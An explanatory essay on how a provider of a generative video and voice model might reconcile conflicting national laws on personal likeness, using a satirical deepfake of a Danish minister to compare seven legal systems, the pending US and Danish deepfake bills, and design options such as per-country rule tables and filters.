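# One Generative AI Model Under Conflicting National Rules on Personal Likeness

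## National rules on personal likeness and where they conflict

A generative AI model that produces images, video or speech can depict real people. The company that runs such a model as a service and sets its rules (the provider) usually offers one model in many countries. Those countries have different rules on who controls a person's likeness (the features by which others recognise them, chiefly face, body and voice) and on how far satire, news and comment may override that control. A provider can respond in four broad ways. It can follow the law of each user's country, apply the strictest rule everywhere, keep its home country's speech standard, or write a single company rule based on the consent of the person depicted.

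Suppose a user in the United States asks a model for a realistic video of a living Danish minister singing a song that mocks her own government. The user makes and posts the clip without asking the minister, and people watch it in Denmark and India.

*Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), a report in the Danish tabloid B.T., quotes Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, on a video that someone made from a photograph on her profile, in which she seemed to speak. She granted that the clip may have ended with the word "satire" or appeared on a satire page, but she still found it deeply intrusive to see her face and body turned into something that viewers could, at worst, mistake for her.

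### The claims and the ties to a country

Several kinds of legal claim could apply to the clip. A personality right is a right to control the use of one's image, name or voice, grounded in dignity or privacy. Private people hold it as well as celebrities, and it applies even if no one profits from the use. A right of publicity, which exists mostly in the law of US states, is a right to control the commercial use of one's identity. It works like property, so an actor can license it, and in many states heirs inherit it. The minister has a stronger claim under a personality right than under a right of publicity, because the clip mocks her and sells nothing.

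A data protection claim is based on the duties of organisations that handle information about identifiable people. In the notes to its *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, the Danish Ministry of Culture says that an imitation of a voice or an appearance may be personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if someone can in practice identify the person from it. The claim is made against whoever processes the data, so it can cover the generation of a clip on the provider's servers, whereas many image rights apply only when somebody publishes the clip. The ministry adds that data protection rules give way where they would conflict with freedom of expression.

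Speech protections limit how far countries can restrict the use of a person's likeness. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains American legislatures and courts from penalising speech, especially political mockery. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights also protects expression, but it lets states restrict speech to protect other people's reputation or rights, and judges weigh the two interests case by case.

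A country's rules apply only if some fact, called a connecting factor, ties the case to that country. The clip has three possible connecting factors: the user is in the United States, the person depicted is in Denmark, and the audience is in Denmark and India. Which factor a court uses can decide the outcome. After the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, the trustees of her estate sued the Franklin Mint, an American maker of collectibles, in California over products that bore her image. California gave heirs a right of publicity, but Britain recognised no such right after death. In *Cairns v. Franklin Mint* (2002), a federal appeals court applied British law because Diana had lived in Britain, and rejected the claim even though much of the market was American.

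The European Union has no common rule on which country's law governs these claims. Its regulation on the law applicable to torts, known as Rome II, excludes privacy and personality rights, so national rules decide. The Danish draft also leaves choice of law and jurisdiction to the ordinary rules. Since each country chooses its own connecting factor, several countries' laws can apply to the same clip, and a provider cannot assume that complying with one means complying with the others.

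### Seven legal systems and one clip

American law imposes little liability on the user who made the video. As of early December 2026, there is no federal right of publicity, and state rights mainly cover advertising and merchandise. California's Civil Code, for example, lets a living person sue over the unauthorised use of her name, voice or likeness on products or in advertising. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 goes further by expressly protecting the voice and by covering anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission.

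A non-commercial clip that ridicules a politician is close to the centre of what the First Amendment protects. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) the Supreme Court held that a public figure cannot recover for emotional distress over a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact, made knowingly or recklessly. The clip's realism weakens its claim to this protection, because much of the audience may take a convincing video for a recording, whereas no reasonable reader took the Falwell parody for fact.

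Danish law already protects the minister through several separate rules, listed in the notes to the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*. Two unwritten principles, which the Supreme Court applied in judgments of 1965 and 2010, forbid commercial use of a person's picture without consent and allow compensation for unlawful publication. Section 264e of the Criminal Code sets a fine or up to six months in prison for sharing material that improperly manipulates another person's appearance. The word "improperly" leaves room for parody and satire, especially of well-known people. The section also punishes producing such material, even without sharing it, if it is sexual. Under current law, the singing minister would therefore have a case only if the clip went beyond mockery into deception or defamation.

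Germany has one of the oldest image rights still in use. A 1907 statute, the Kunsturhebergesetz, requires a person's consent before anyone distributes or publicly displays their picture. For ten years after the person's death, relatives must consent instead. The statute exempts pictures from contemporary history, which include most images of politicians at work, unless a legitimate interest of the person outweighs publication. German courts protect the voice through a general personality right derived from the constitution. They also treat realistic manipulation with suspicion. In 2005 the Federal Constitutional Court considered a magazine's photomontage of Ron Sommer, a former head of Deutsche Telekom, seated on a crumbling company logo. Readers could see that the montage was a joke, but not that the magazine had also changed the proportions of his face by computer. The court held that freedom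 of expression does not protect a hidden alteration of this kind, because people read a photograph as a statement about how somebody looks. A realistic fabricated video of a minister consists almost entirely of such alterations, so in Germany much would depend on whether viewers could tell it was fabricated.

English law has no image right. The Court of Appeal restated this in 2015, in the singer Rihanna's case against the clothing chain Topshop over a T-shirt that carried her photograph. She won, but only through passing off, the rule against misleading buyers about who made or endorsed a product. The Danish minister would have to show serious harm to her reputation, misuse of private information or a breach of data protection law, and a song about government policy seems unlikely to involve any of these. Intimate images are an exception, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it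 an offence in England and Wales to create or request one of an adult without consent.

In India, judges have built the law case by case. In 2023 the Delhi High Court barred a list of defendants, some unidentified, from using AI or other means to exploit the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image, voice and catchphrase. The Bombay High Court went further in 2024, in a case brought by the singer Arijit Singh, and treated supplying AI tools that convert any voice into a celebrity's as itself a violation. Both claimants were Indian celebrities with commercial value to protect, so a foreign politician would be a less familiar plaintiff. The Delhi High Court stated in a 2023 dispute over digital trading cards of cricketers that satire is lawful. It also held that year, in a case about the late actor Sushant Singh Rajput, that personality rights end at death.

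Indian rules in force since 20 February 2026 add duties for intermediaries. Services that let users create synthetic media must label it prominently and prevent output that falsely portrays a real person in a way likely to deceive. Whether a clip deceives depends partly on its audience, which the text of a satire exception does not capture. A Danish viewer who knows the minister and her policies sees the joke at once, but someone in Chennai who doesn't recognize her and sees a forty-second extract without a caption may see a politician singing and miss the satire.

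Japanese courts have also created likeness rights without a statute. In a 2005 case about a magazine's pictures of a criminal defendant in court, the Supreme Court held that taking or publishing someone's picture is unlawful if it intrudes further than a person must tolerate in social life. Judges weigh the person's position, the place, the purpose and the manner. The court defined a separate publicity right in 2012, after the pop duo Pink Lady sued over old photographs that a magazine had printed with an article on dieting by dancing. It ruled that a use infringes this right only if its sole purpose is to exploit a famous image's power to attract customers, and the duo lost. The singing minister would also lose a publicity claim. To win under the 2005 test, she would need to persuade a court that the mockery went beyond what a politician must tolerate.

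China comes closest to banning the making of the clip itself. Article 1019 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2021, bars anyone from making, using or publishing a person's likeness without consent, and names forgery by information technology as a form of infringement. Article 1023 extends the protection to the voice. The listed exceptions include news reporting, teaching and a general public-interest clause, but not satire. Separate rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require providers of face- or voice-editing functions to prompt users to inform the person concerned and get their separate consent. Since September 2025, AI-made media must also carry a label.

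The position in early December 2026, with the two pending bills in rows of their own, is as follows.

| Law | Who has protection | Making or sharing | Satire and comment | After death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, in force | People whose identity others exploit commercially; varies by state | Mostly commercial use | Very wide under the First Amendment | Varies: nothing in some states, 40 years in New York, 70 in California |
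| United States, NO FAKES Act (pending) | Every individual | Making replicas public; supplying tools aimed at specific people | Excluded from liability if bona fide | 10 years, renewable up to 70 |
| Denmark, in force | Everyone, through several separate rules | Sharing; making only if sexual | Wide, more so for well-known targets | Partial, for example 20 years for defamation |
| Denmark, bill (pending) | Everyone, foreigners included | Sharing with the public | Exempt unless it is seriously harmful misinformation | 50 years |
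| Germany | Everyone | Distribution and display; making in some cases | Wide, but not for hidden manipulation | 10 years for pictures |
| United Kingdom | No general image right | Making only if intimate | Wide | Almost nothing |
| India | In practice celebrities, through court orders | Sharing, and in some orders the tools | Lawful in principle; labels required | Courts have mostly refused |
| Japan | Everyone for portraits, the famous for publicity | Both, if beyond what one must tolerate | Weighed case by case | Generally nothing |
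| China | Everyone | Both | No express exception | No fixed term; close relatives may sue |

Under these rules, the same forty-second video is legally safe in the United States and Britain, probably safe in Denmark under current law, open to dispute in Germany, Japan and India, and presumptively unlawful in China. The countries would differ less over an advertisement, which the minister could stop on some legal ground in nearly all of them, and less still over a sexual image.

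### The American and Danish bills compared

Two pending measures would each create a statutory right against digital replicas (deepfakes), which are realistic computer-made imitations of an identifiable person's face or voice. They are the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4591, and Denmark's amendment to its Copyright Act. The amendment's detailed terms appear in a Danish draft with a start date of 1 July 2026. The bill that the government introduced in October keeps the draft's central compromise. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that satire, parody and political or social criticism stay lawful unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others.

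The American bill, the NO FAKES Act, and the Danish draft would both protect a schoolteacher as well as a minister. The American bill defines an individual as any human being, living or dead, with no test of fame or nationality. Senator Chris Coons, one of its sponsors, gave the examples of "Tom Hanks or an 8th grader in Wilmington" in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Section 73a of the Danish draft covers the physical characteristics of all natural persons, including foreign nationals. Section 65a covers imitations of artistic performances, but only for nationals or residents of the European Economic Area. If a Danish user generated an imitation of a performance by an American singer living outside that area, she could object in Denmark to the use of her face and voice but not to the imitation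 of her performance.

Both the American and Danish bills restrict making a replica available to the public, not generating it. Donaldson (2026), in a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the American bill as imposing liability on those who produce or distribute an unauthorised replica, but the operative text covers only displaying, distributing or otherwise making a replica available to the public. The committee's amendment also removed the word "produced" from the clauses on news and satire, which now refer only to how a replica "is used". Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act*, a legal commentary, gives the example of a deepfake shown at a private party, which the Danish ban would not cover.

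What the American bill adds is liability for certain tools. A company is liable for supplying a product or service in any of these cases:

- it designed the product primarily to produce unauthorised replicas of one or more specifically identified people;
- the product has little other commercial purpose or use;
- the company markets the product for that purpose, or knowingly works with someone who does.

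A voice pack of the Danish minister would qualify. A general video model that can depict her would not, and under a safe harbour, supplying a product that is merely capable of making replicas creates no liability for those that users publish with it. So under either bill the American provider could give the finished clip to its user without breaking the new law. It could become liable if it also ran a public feed where the user posted the clip. An online service covered by the American bill would then have to take the clip down after a valid notice, as soon as is technically and practically feasible. A service built on user uploads would also have to remove later uploads that match the clip's digital fingerprint.

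Removal is the main aim of the Danish text as well. According to the notes in the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, the ministry intends the new rules primarily to make the EU's Digital Services Act apply, under which hosting services must act on notices of illegal content. Once the law makes an imitation illegal, the person imitated can send such a notice. The draft attaches no criminal penalty to section 73a and leaves compensation to the civil courts, but liability does not depend on intent, so a person who carelessly shares a fake is also liable. The American bill instead requires knowledge or notice for liability, and it specifies the amounts owed. A private individual owes at least $5,000 per work. An online service that has made a good-faith effort to comply owes at least $25,000, and one that has not can owe up to $750,000 for a single work.

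The texts differ on satire. The American bill excludes satire and parody from liability, along with commentary, criticism and scholarship, if the use is "bona fide" and in keeping with the public interest. A separate exclusion for documentary and biographical works does not apply if the replica creates a false impression that the person took part. The satire clause has no such condition. A court could still read one into "bona fide", but as written, the bill allows satire that fools people. No exclusion applies to sexually explicit depictions.

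The Danish draft's main test is confusion, and an imitation is "realistic" only if people are likely to mistake it for the real person. According to the notes, a figure with discreet fangs or elven ears may still be realistic, whereas neon green skin and pink eyes count against realism. A realistic imitation that is mainly satire is exempt unless it is misinformation that could seriously harm others' rights or essential interests, including life, health, private life, reputation and property. Judges would consider, among other things, whether the scene could plausibly have occurred. A minister probably could not have been filmed singing against her own government, which supports the user's claim to the exemption. That claim would look much weaker if the clip showed her calmly announcing a policy she never adopted.

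Danish critics have focused on this limit. Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*, a question put to the minister in the Danish parliament, relays the think tank Justitia's objection that Danish law does not clearly define misinformation, so satirists and critics of power cannot tell where the exception ends. B.T. reports that Stampe concedes the line will be hard to draw and leaves it to the courts. Leaving it to the courts may suit a constitutional tradition, but it gives little help to a provider whose system has to answer a prompt in seconds.

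Labelling an imitation as AI-generated can protect its maker in one country and not in another. The American NO FAKES bill expressly rules out the defence that a defendant disclosed the use of AI or stated that the replica was unauthorised. The notes to the Danish draft say that an imitation which clearly states its artificial origin will not normally create the confusion that the ban requires, and that clearly marked satire poses no risk that calls for intervention. Similarly, Article 226-8 of the French Penal Code, as amended in 2024, punishes sharing AI-made images or speech of a person without consent only if the artificial origin is neither obvious nor expressly stated. A bold caption across the singing minister would greatly help the defence in Denmark or France, but under the American bill it would count, at most, as evidence that the satire was genuine.

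Denmark would protect everyone for 50 years after the year of death. The American maximum is 70 years, but the basic term is ten. Heirs can then renew for five years at a time if they show authorised public use of the voice or likeness during the preceding two years. A film or recording that remains on sale counts as such use, so an estate with a back catalogue can hold the right for 70 years. Most ministers leave no catalogue, and the protection of their likeness would lapse after ten years, 40 years earlier than in Denmark.

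Scholars have also questioned Denmark's decision to put the rule in its copyright statute. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights*, argue that a rule about identity does not belong in copyright law and call the proposal flawed in both concept and purpose. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the Danish authorities do not intend to give citizens a new copyright, and interprets the draft as an attempt to supplement, and perhaps codify, unwritten personality rights. The classification matters in practice because a provider can build a licensing business on the American right, which is explicitly a form of property. Its holder can license it for up to ten years at a time during life and leave it by will. The Danish right is based on dignity and public trust, even though it is in a copyright statute.

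### Where the texts stand

Neither bill was in force in early December 2026. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, counts the version of 20 May as the fourth in about three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June and reported it to the full Senate on 24 June. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it on his own on 30 September. He blocked it again on 17 November. Others object to it on free-speech grounds. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. If enacted, the act would take effect 180 days later.

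The timetable for Denmark's deepfake rules has slipped repeatedly. Nine parties agreed on the plan on 26 June 2025. *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from the EU advisory service IP Helpdesk, records that Denmark notified its draft to the European Commission, which sent comments on 3 February 2026. One draft set a start date of 31 March 2026 and another 1 July 2026, but both dates passed without a law. Stampe introduced the present bill on 8 October 2026 and hopes it can take effect at the new year. No press report of a final vote had appeared by early December. The culture ministry, Kulturministeriet, has stated that the rules apply only in Denmark. Cyprus legislated sooner, in March 2026.

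Intimate images are the one area where binding rules have moved ahead of the general bills. In the United States, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2025. According to Arab Times' *Denmark eyes new law to stop AI deepfakes*, the act makes it illegal to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of a person without consent, including deepfakes. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Dennemeyer's *A new sense of self*, a commentary from an intellectual property firm, notes that the act covers only intimate images, so it does not apply to a deepfake of a minister singing.

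The EU's AI Act regulates disclosure and leaves consent mostly to other laws. Article 50, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires providers to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable form and professional users to disclose that their deepfakes are artificial. A discreet disclosure is enough for evidently satirical or artistic work. An American who makes the clip for fun does not have to disclose it, because the act does not treat purely personal use as deployment, but the provider must still mark the output if it offers the model in the EU. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on an amendment that gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to introduce the machine-readable marks. The amendment also banned, from the same day, AI systems that create sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.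 That ban covers the tool and the act of generation, which the Danish bill does not regulate.

### Divergence and true conflict

In most of these differences, one country forbids something that another permits but does not require. American law allows the user to make the clip but does not require a provider to make it for him, while Chinese law forbids making it without the minister's consent. A provider that declines the request everywhere therefore complies with both countries' laws, but it also refuses to make a piece of satire that was lawful where the user was.

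The US Supreme Court drew this line in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), a competition case against London reinsurers whose conduct was lawful in Britain. The majority found no true conflict because British law did not require the reinsurers to do what American law prohibited, so they could comply with both. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that this test was too narrow, because courts ordinarily see a conflict wherever two laws would produce different outcomes, and then ask which country has the better claim to govern. In the minister's case, the majority's test is useful to a provider's engineers, who need to know whether a lawful setting exists at all. Scalia's objection explains why people still disagree after the engineers have found that setting, because always obeying the stricter law lets the most restrictive country decide, however slight its connection with the clip.

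Labels easily pass the majority's test. China and India require them, and the AI Act requires marking. The Danish bill would reward labelling, while the American bill would not count it as a defence. None of these laws or bills forbids labels, so a provider can meet all the labelling rules by labelling every clip.

Two laws truly conflict only when one forbids what the other requires, and none of the likeness laws above requires a provider to depict anyone. One of the closest American examples comes from outside likeness law, a 2021 Texas statute that prohibits large social media platforms from removing posts because of the viewpoint they express. If it applied to the minister's clip, a platform might have to keep the clip up in Texas even though a Danish court had ordered its removal. In 2024 the Supreme Court returned the challenge to that statute to the lower courts and strongly indicated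 that a platform's choices about its own feed are protected speech.

In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned more than a dozen technology companies that censoring Americans to comply with foreign law could count as an unfair or deceptive practice. In his letter he raised the possibility that a company might simplify its work by applying one foreign standard to all users. If the commission enforced Ferguson's position against a provider, refusing the clip worldwide would also carry a legal risk. The provider could usually avoid the conflict by refusing Danish or Chinese users and still serving American ones, because a country that restricts the clip for its own audience seldom demands that it be withheld from Americans.

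## The case for following the law of each user's country

A provider that follows the law of each user's country would make the singing-minister clip for an American and refuse the same request from Shanghai. Countries differ in how they balance a person's control of her face against other people's freedom to mock her, and Danish voters can change the Danish balance at an election. An American satirist has no vote in Denmark, so Denmark has a weak claim to decide what he may show other Americans. If every country regulates only its own users, a provider can also obey all of them at once, without deciding whose view of satire is better.

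Democratic legislatures and courts make rules in public and answer for them, whereas companies write most of the policies that now steer AI models, often with little outside scrutiny. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to prefer law to a company's own policy. They treat compliance with law as a minimum, to which a provider can add other commitments.

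Some of the governments concerned describe their own rules as applying within their borders. *Værn mod deling af digitale efterligninger af personlige kendetegn* (Danish Ministry of Culture, 2025), the agreement between nine Danish parties on deepfakes, allows content that a platform has taken down in Denmark to stay visible to people who open the platform from other countries. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, took the same position when it opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 over sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot. It wrote that the Online Safety Act "does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see", and that platforms have ways to protect people in the UK without cutting off users elsewhere. Both statements are about what people see, so they leave open the case of a user abroad who turns a Danish or British woman's likeness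 into a clip for an audience abroad.

Platforms hold this view too. Meta writes in *Global restrictions* that it will "strongly oppose any extraterritorial legal demands" and appeal against them where it can.

### Withholding a post and withholding a clip

Social platforms have followed local law in this way for more than a decade. In 2012 Twitter, now X, told outside developers that its data would list the countries where an account was withheld. The account would stay visible everywhere else. In *About country withheld content*, X still promises to withhold a post only where a legal demand or local law applies, and to notify the author unless the law forbids it.

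Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law* describes how the company does this in stages. Staff first check a reported post against the company's worldwide rules and remove it everywhere if it breaks them. If it doesn't, lawyers check whether the demand is valid and whether the post breaks local law. Meta then carries out a human rights assessment, which includes checking whether a narrower measure would be enough. It blocks the post only after these checks, and only in the country concerned. The exception is advertisements, which Meta removes globally.

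All of this depends on having a finished post, which a court can identify by its address and a lawyer can spend a day reviewing. A generative model has nothing to withhold until it has made a clip, so the provider has to judge from the prompt, within seconds, whether the clip would be lawful. In practice, the provider must write rules for whole classes of request and apply them automatically.

Meta avoids automatically restricting ordinary posts across a country unless the law compels it. When the law does, Meta says it tests the restriction for accuracy, periodically reviews whether the law still requires it, and notifies affected users. In its report for the second half of 2025, Meta links comparatively high restriction totals to the few countries with such obligations. A generator that follows local law would apply restrictions automatically all the time, so its provider would need similar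 precautions from the start.

### From a location to a rule

The provider first estimates where the user is. Every request comes from a network address, and databases match addresses to places. *IPGeoAI* (2026) describes a commercial system that each day predicts a city for every address it has observed, then groups the cities into regions and countries so other services can look up a location immediately. The address shows where a connection joins the internet, so an office worker may appear to be at a head office abroad. X's *How to change your country settings* lists satellite positioning and nearby wireless networks as further signals, and X lets users change the country themselves. A provider that charges users can also check which country issued the payment card.

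These signals can point to different countries. An American on holiday in Copenhagen has a Danish network address, an American card and an American account. The provider must decide whether to apply the law of the country where the user is or the country where the user lives. Using the user's location fits the idea that a country governs what happens on its territory, but the rules then change when the user crosses a border.

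Next, the system checks a rule table. Each row is a country or territory, and each column is a kind of depiction, such as a sexual image, an advertisement, a cloned voice or realistic political mockery. The cells contain actions: allow, label, ask for proof of consent, or refuse. Kolt and colleagues similarly suggest that systems consult regularly updated legal databases as they answer. They also call for tests of whether systems identify the right jurisdiction.

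The table's rows need care because one country may require several. The *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* does not apply to Greenland or the Faroe Islands, although a royal decree could extend it to Greenland, so the Kingdom of Denmark would need separate rows for Denmark, Greenland and the Faroe Islands. The cells are harder to fill in, because each must replace a judge's view of a particular piece of satire with a test a machine can apply.

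The system can then apply the rule at four points. First, the provider can add it to the instructions the model receives with each request. Because the model interprets the request as a whole, it can follow an instruction to treat open mockery of a minister differently from a fake announcement in her name. But models follow instructions imperfectly, and naming a country in them can affect unrelated answers.

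Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, measured this side effect in five language models. They gave each model 100 open-ended prompts unrelated to place and repeated them for 193 countries. Without a stated location, at most 0.04% of answers mentioned the country. When the system instructions named the user's country, the share ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 21.6% for Llama 3.1-8B. For example, when one model was told that the user was in Kiribati and asked for a metaphor about time, it compared time to a tide in Kiribati. Even the word "Unknown" in place of a country raised Llama's rate to 2.2%. Newer models and video generators may behave differently, but the result suggests giving the model the rule without the user's location.

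A filter on the request works before the model has made anything. It can catch the minister's name or an uploaded photograph of a face, but it is weaker against indirect descriptions and cannot predict how realistic the result will be. The provider still needs a check at this stage for users in China, because Chinese law forbids making the likeness and a later check would come after the infringement.

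An output filter can compare the face and voice in the finished clip with those of known people, and detect nudity or a missing label. It needs to check sound and picture separately. The notes to the Danish draft point out that people often watch videos without sound, or hear them without seeing the picture, so both should make the satire clear. No filter can determine from the clip alone whether the minister agreed to it or where the user will post it.

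The bluntest option is to switch off a feature, such as voice cloning or animating uploaded photographs, for a whole country. This treats satire and fraud alike, but it is predictable because it does not depend on judging content. According to Google's developer documentation in 2025, its Imagen image models had a setting that allowed pictures of both adults and children, but the setting was unavailable in the EU, Britain, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa.

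These controls change what goes into the model or what comes out, but not its weights, the numerical values it learned in training. One set of weights can therefore serve every country, and the provider can update a rule on the day a law takes effect. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found working content filters at Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the four vendors it examined. Google's cloud customers can adjust the filter for hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material. Unauthorised likeness is not among those four categories, so a provider would probably need its own classifier for it.

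Because the weights are unchanged, the model can still make the forbidden clip, and a wrong guess about the user's location is enough to let it through. Ansari rates the filters as adequate only when the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. People who download a model's weights and run it on their own machines bypass the provider's location check.

Regional hosting determines where a company processes data, which is a separate matter from whose law the model follows. It matters for privacy law, speed and capacity. *HACO* (2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Azure Foundry, where customers choose between global, data-zone and regional deployment. Under the global option, any Azure region that has the model may process a request. A Danish user's prompt could therefore run on a server in Virginia while the model still applies the Danish rule. Kolt and colleagues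 list server location among the possible connecting factors, but it would be a poor choice for likeness, because heavy traffic at one data centre could send the request to another country and change the answer.

### Training a model to take account of place

Janowicz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Truth?*, propose a more ambitious approach, in which the model itself learns how appropriate answers vary by place. They call this geo-alignment. In their definition, q is a user's query, g is its geographic context, S is the spread of answers that a system gives, and L is the spread of answers that would be appropriate locally. The system is geo-aligned if, for every q and g,

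D(L(·|q,g), S(·|q,g)) < ε

where D measures the difference between the two spreads and ε is the largest acceptable gap.

Janowicz and colleagues give the example of whether someone in the United States can buy pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, over the counter. The example uses invented figures, in which the right mix of answers is 80% "with an ID", 15% "requires prescription" and 5% a warning about doping rules in sport. A system that gives the first answer 99.8% of the time and splits the rest equally has a divergence of 0.771 from that mix. One that divides its answers 70, 20 and 10 is much closer, with a divergence of 0.029. When the researchers put the question to several AI systems in June 2025, some gave only an American answer and none mentioned sport.

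To build such a system, they would start from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. The rules would have to vary by region and period, and the model would have to learn which questions depend on place. If a rule changes often, the model could retrieve the current version from a geographic database. If local information is missing, it could infer the rule from neighbouring regions, or assume that a region's rule also holds for its parts.

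Likeness law is a bad fit for that last step. Germany and Denmark share a border, yet the Danish bill would protect the dead for far longer than German law does, and a rule for a whole state may not apply in one of its parts, as with Greenland. Janowicz and colleagues also acknowledge that an average score overlooks rare cases, and a rare clip may be the one that leads to a lawsuit. A deeper problem is that g stands for one place at one time, but the minister's clip involves several countries.

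### The user, the minister and the audience

Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose the connecting factor. Until someone else decides, the provider chooses it when designing its rule table. The table below applies three possible connecting factors to the minister's clip, first for the American user and then for someone who makes the same request from China. In both cases the intended audience is in Denmark and India.

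| Country whose law decides | Request from the United States | Same request from China |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | Make the clip | Refuse without the minister's consent |
| The minister's | Make the clip; apply Danish limits if the provider publishes it | Same as for the American |
| The audience's | Make the clip; show it in Denmark if the satire is clear; label it in India and block it there if it is likely to deceive | Same as for the American |

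If the law of the user's country applies, the American gets his clip and the minister's objections have no effect at the generation stage. A user in Denmark would get it too, because the Danish bill does not restrict generation.

If the law of the minister's country applied, Danish law would protect her against users everywhere. But the same principle would let a Chinese official use Chinese law to stop an American from mocking him, and following the law of the user's country is meant to prevent this kind of rule by strangers. The principle would also cause problems within Denmark, because the Danish draft protects foreigners too. If a Dane published a realistic fake of an American, she would have a claim under Danish law, but a table based only on her home law would omit it. The provider would also need to recognise the person depicted and know where she lives, which is easy for a minister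 but would require a database of private people's faces for a schoolteacher in Aarhus.

Applying the law of the audience's country fits the Danish and British statements best, since both are about what people in those countries can see. But the provider doesn't know who will watch the clip when it makes it. The American may send the file to one friend or post it where thousands of Danes and Indians will watch it. If the provider also runs a public feed, it can apply each viewer's rule there, but it can't do so for a file the user has downloaded.

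A workable policy would therefore apply the law of the user's country to making the clip and the law of each viewer's country to showing it. That would satisfy Denmark and Britain as they describe their rules, but not a court that claims authority over copies shown abroad.

### Objections

The most serious objection is that the person depicted is often in a different country from the user. The Danish minister cannot vote in the United States, yet American law decides whether an American may generate a video of her. The argument that people should not be governed by laws they had no say in therefore applies to her as well as to the satirist. Defenders can reply that Danish law still controls what viewers in Denmark see, and that most of the people who employ her, vote for her or know her are there.

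Some evidence suggests that a national block has its greatest effect on a local audience. *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)* (2025) examined accounts withheld in particular countries, mainly Russian ones in the EU and Turkish ones in Turkey. Likes and reposts fell by 25% and follower growth by 90%, with the largest effects on accounts whose main audience was in the country where they were withheld. Some Russian accounts with readers elsewhere kept growing. These figures measure the reach of political accounts, so they are a reasonable guide to how widely mockery of a minister would spread, but a poor guide to the harm to a private woman, who may suffer more from one copy sent to her employer than from thousands of views by strangers. The reply is therefore stronger for politicians than for private people.

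Critics also object that a person's protection depends on where the user happens to be. A Danish student in Shanghai could not make a clip of her own minister that her sister in Aarhus could make. Defenders answer that laws have always varied by place, as those on pseudoephedrine do, and that travellers expect to follow local rules. This justifies different limits on users, but it is a weaker reason for giving the minister different protection in each country. A drug law mainly protects people where it applies, whereas the person in the clip may never have been to the user's country.

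The claim that each public sets its own rules also assumes that the public had a say. In August 2026, according to Meta's *Case studies*, Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security demanded that Threads, a Meta app, limit the spread of posts about a 2025 traffic incident. Refusal could have led to restrictions on the app. Meta found no breach of its own standards. It kept the topics out of the app's Trending Now list in Vietnam but left the posts visible in feeds and searches. Vietnam is a one-party state, so this demand is hard to describe as the public's choice. A provider can assess such demands against human rights standards, as Meta does, and reject some of them, but it is then choosing which laws to follow.

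## The case for applying the strictest rule everywhere

A provider that applies the strictest rule everywhere would refuse all users any output that any one country prohibits. It would refuse the singing-minister clip to the American as well as to the user in Shanghai.

The main argument for the policy is that clips easily cross borders. An American can lawfully generate one at home and send it to Copenhagen seconds later. The harm falls on the person depicted, wherever the user is. If a schoolteacher's employer in Aarhus receives a fake clip of her, it doesn't help her that the clip was lawful where it was made. If the provider refuses to generate such clips worldwide, at least none of its own users can make one.

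One rule is also cheaper to build, test and explain. A provider that follows local law in 190 countries and sorts requests into ten kinds of depiction has to make 1,900 decisions and test the filters that enforce them, whereas a worldwide rule requires only ten. The provider also no longer needs to work out where users are. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), a study of how EU rules spread to other countries, calls the expense of locating users the identification cost. This cost rises with the penalty for mistaking an EU customer for one from elsewhere, but Siegmann and Anderljung expected it to stay low because a good-faith check of the network address would probably be enough. They add that customers may resent a double standard, as when critics attacked Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries.

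Applying the strictest rule everywhere mostly reduces engineering work. The provider's lawyers must still read the law of all 190 countries to find the strictest rule, and notice when any country's law changes. If they read one country's statute too cautiously, the mistake restricts users everywhere rather than only in that country.

### What the rule permits

Let P₁ be the set of outputs that the first country permits, P₂ the set that the second permits, and so on for all n countries where the provider offers its model. The strictest common rule permits the set

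S = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

which contains only the outputs found in every country's set. An output here includes the facts that matter legally, such as whether it carries a label and whether the person shown agreed to it. Entering another country can shrink S or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it.

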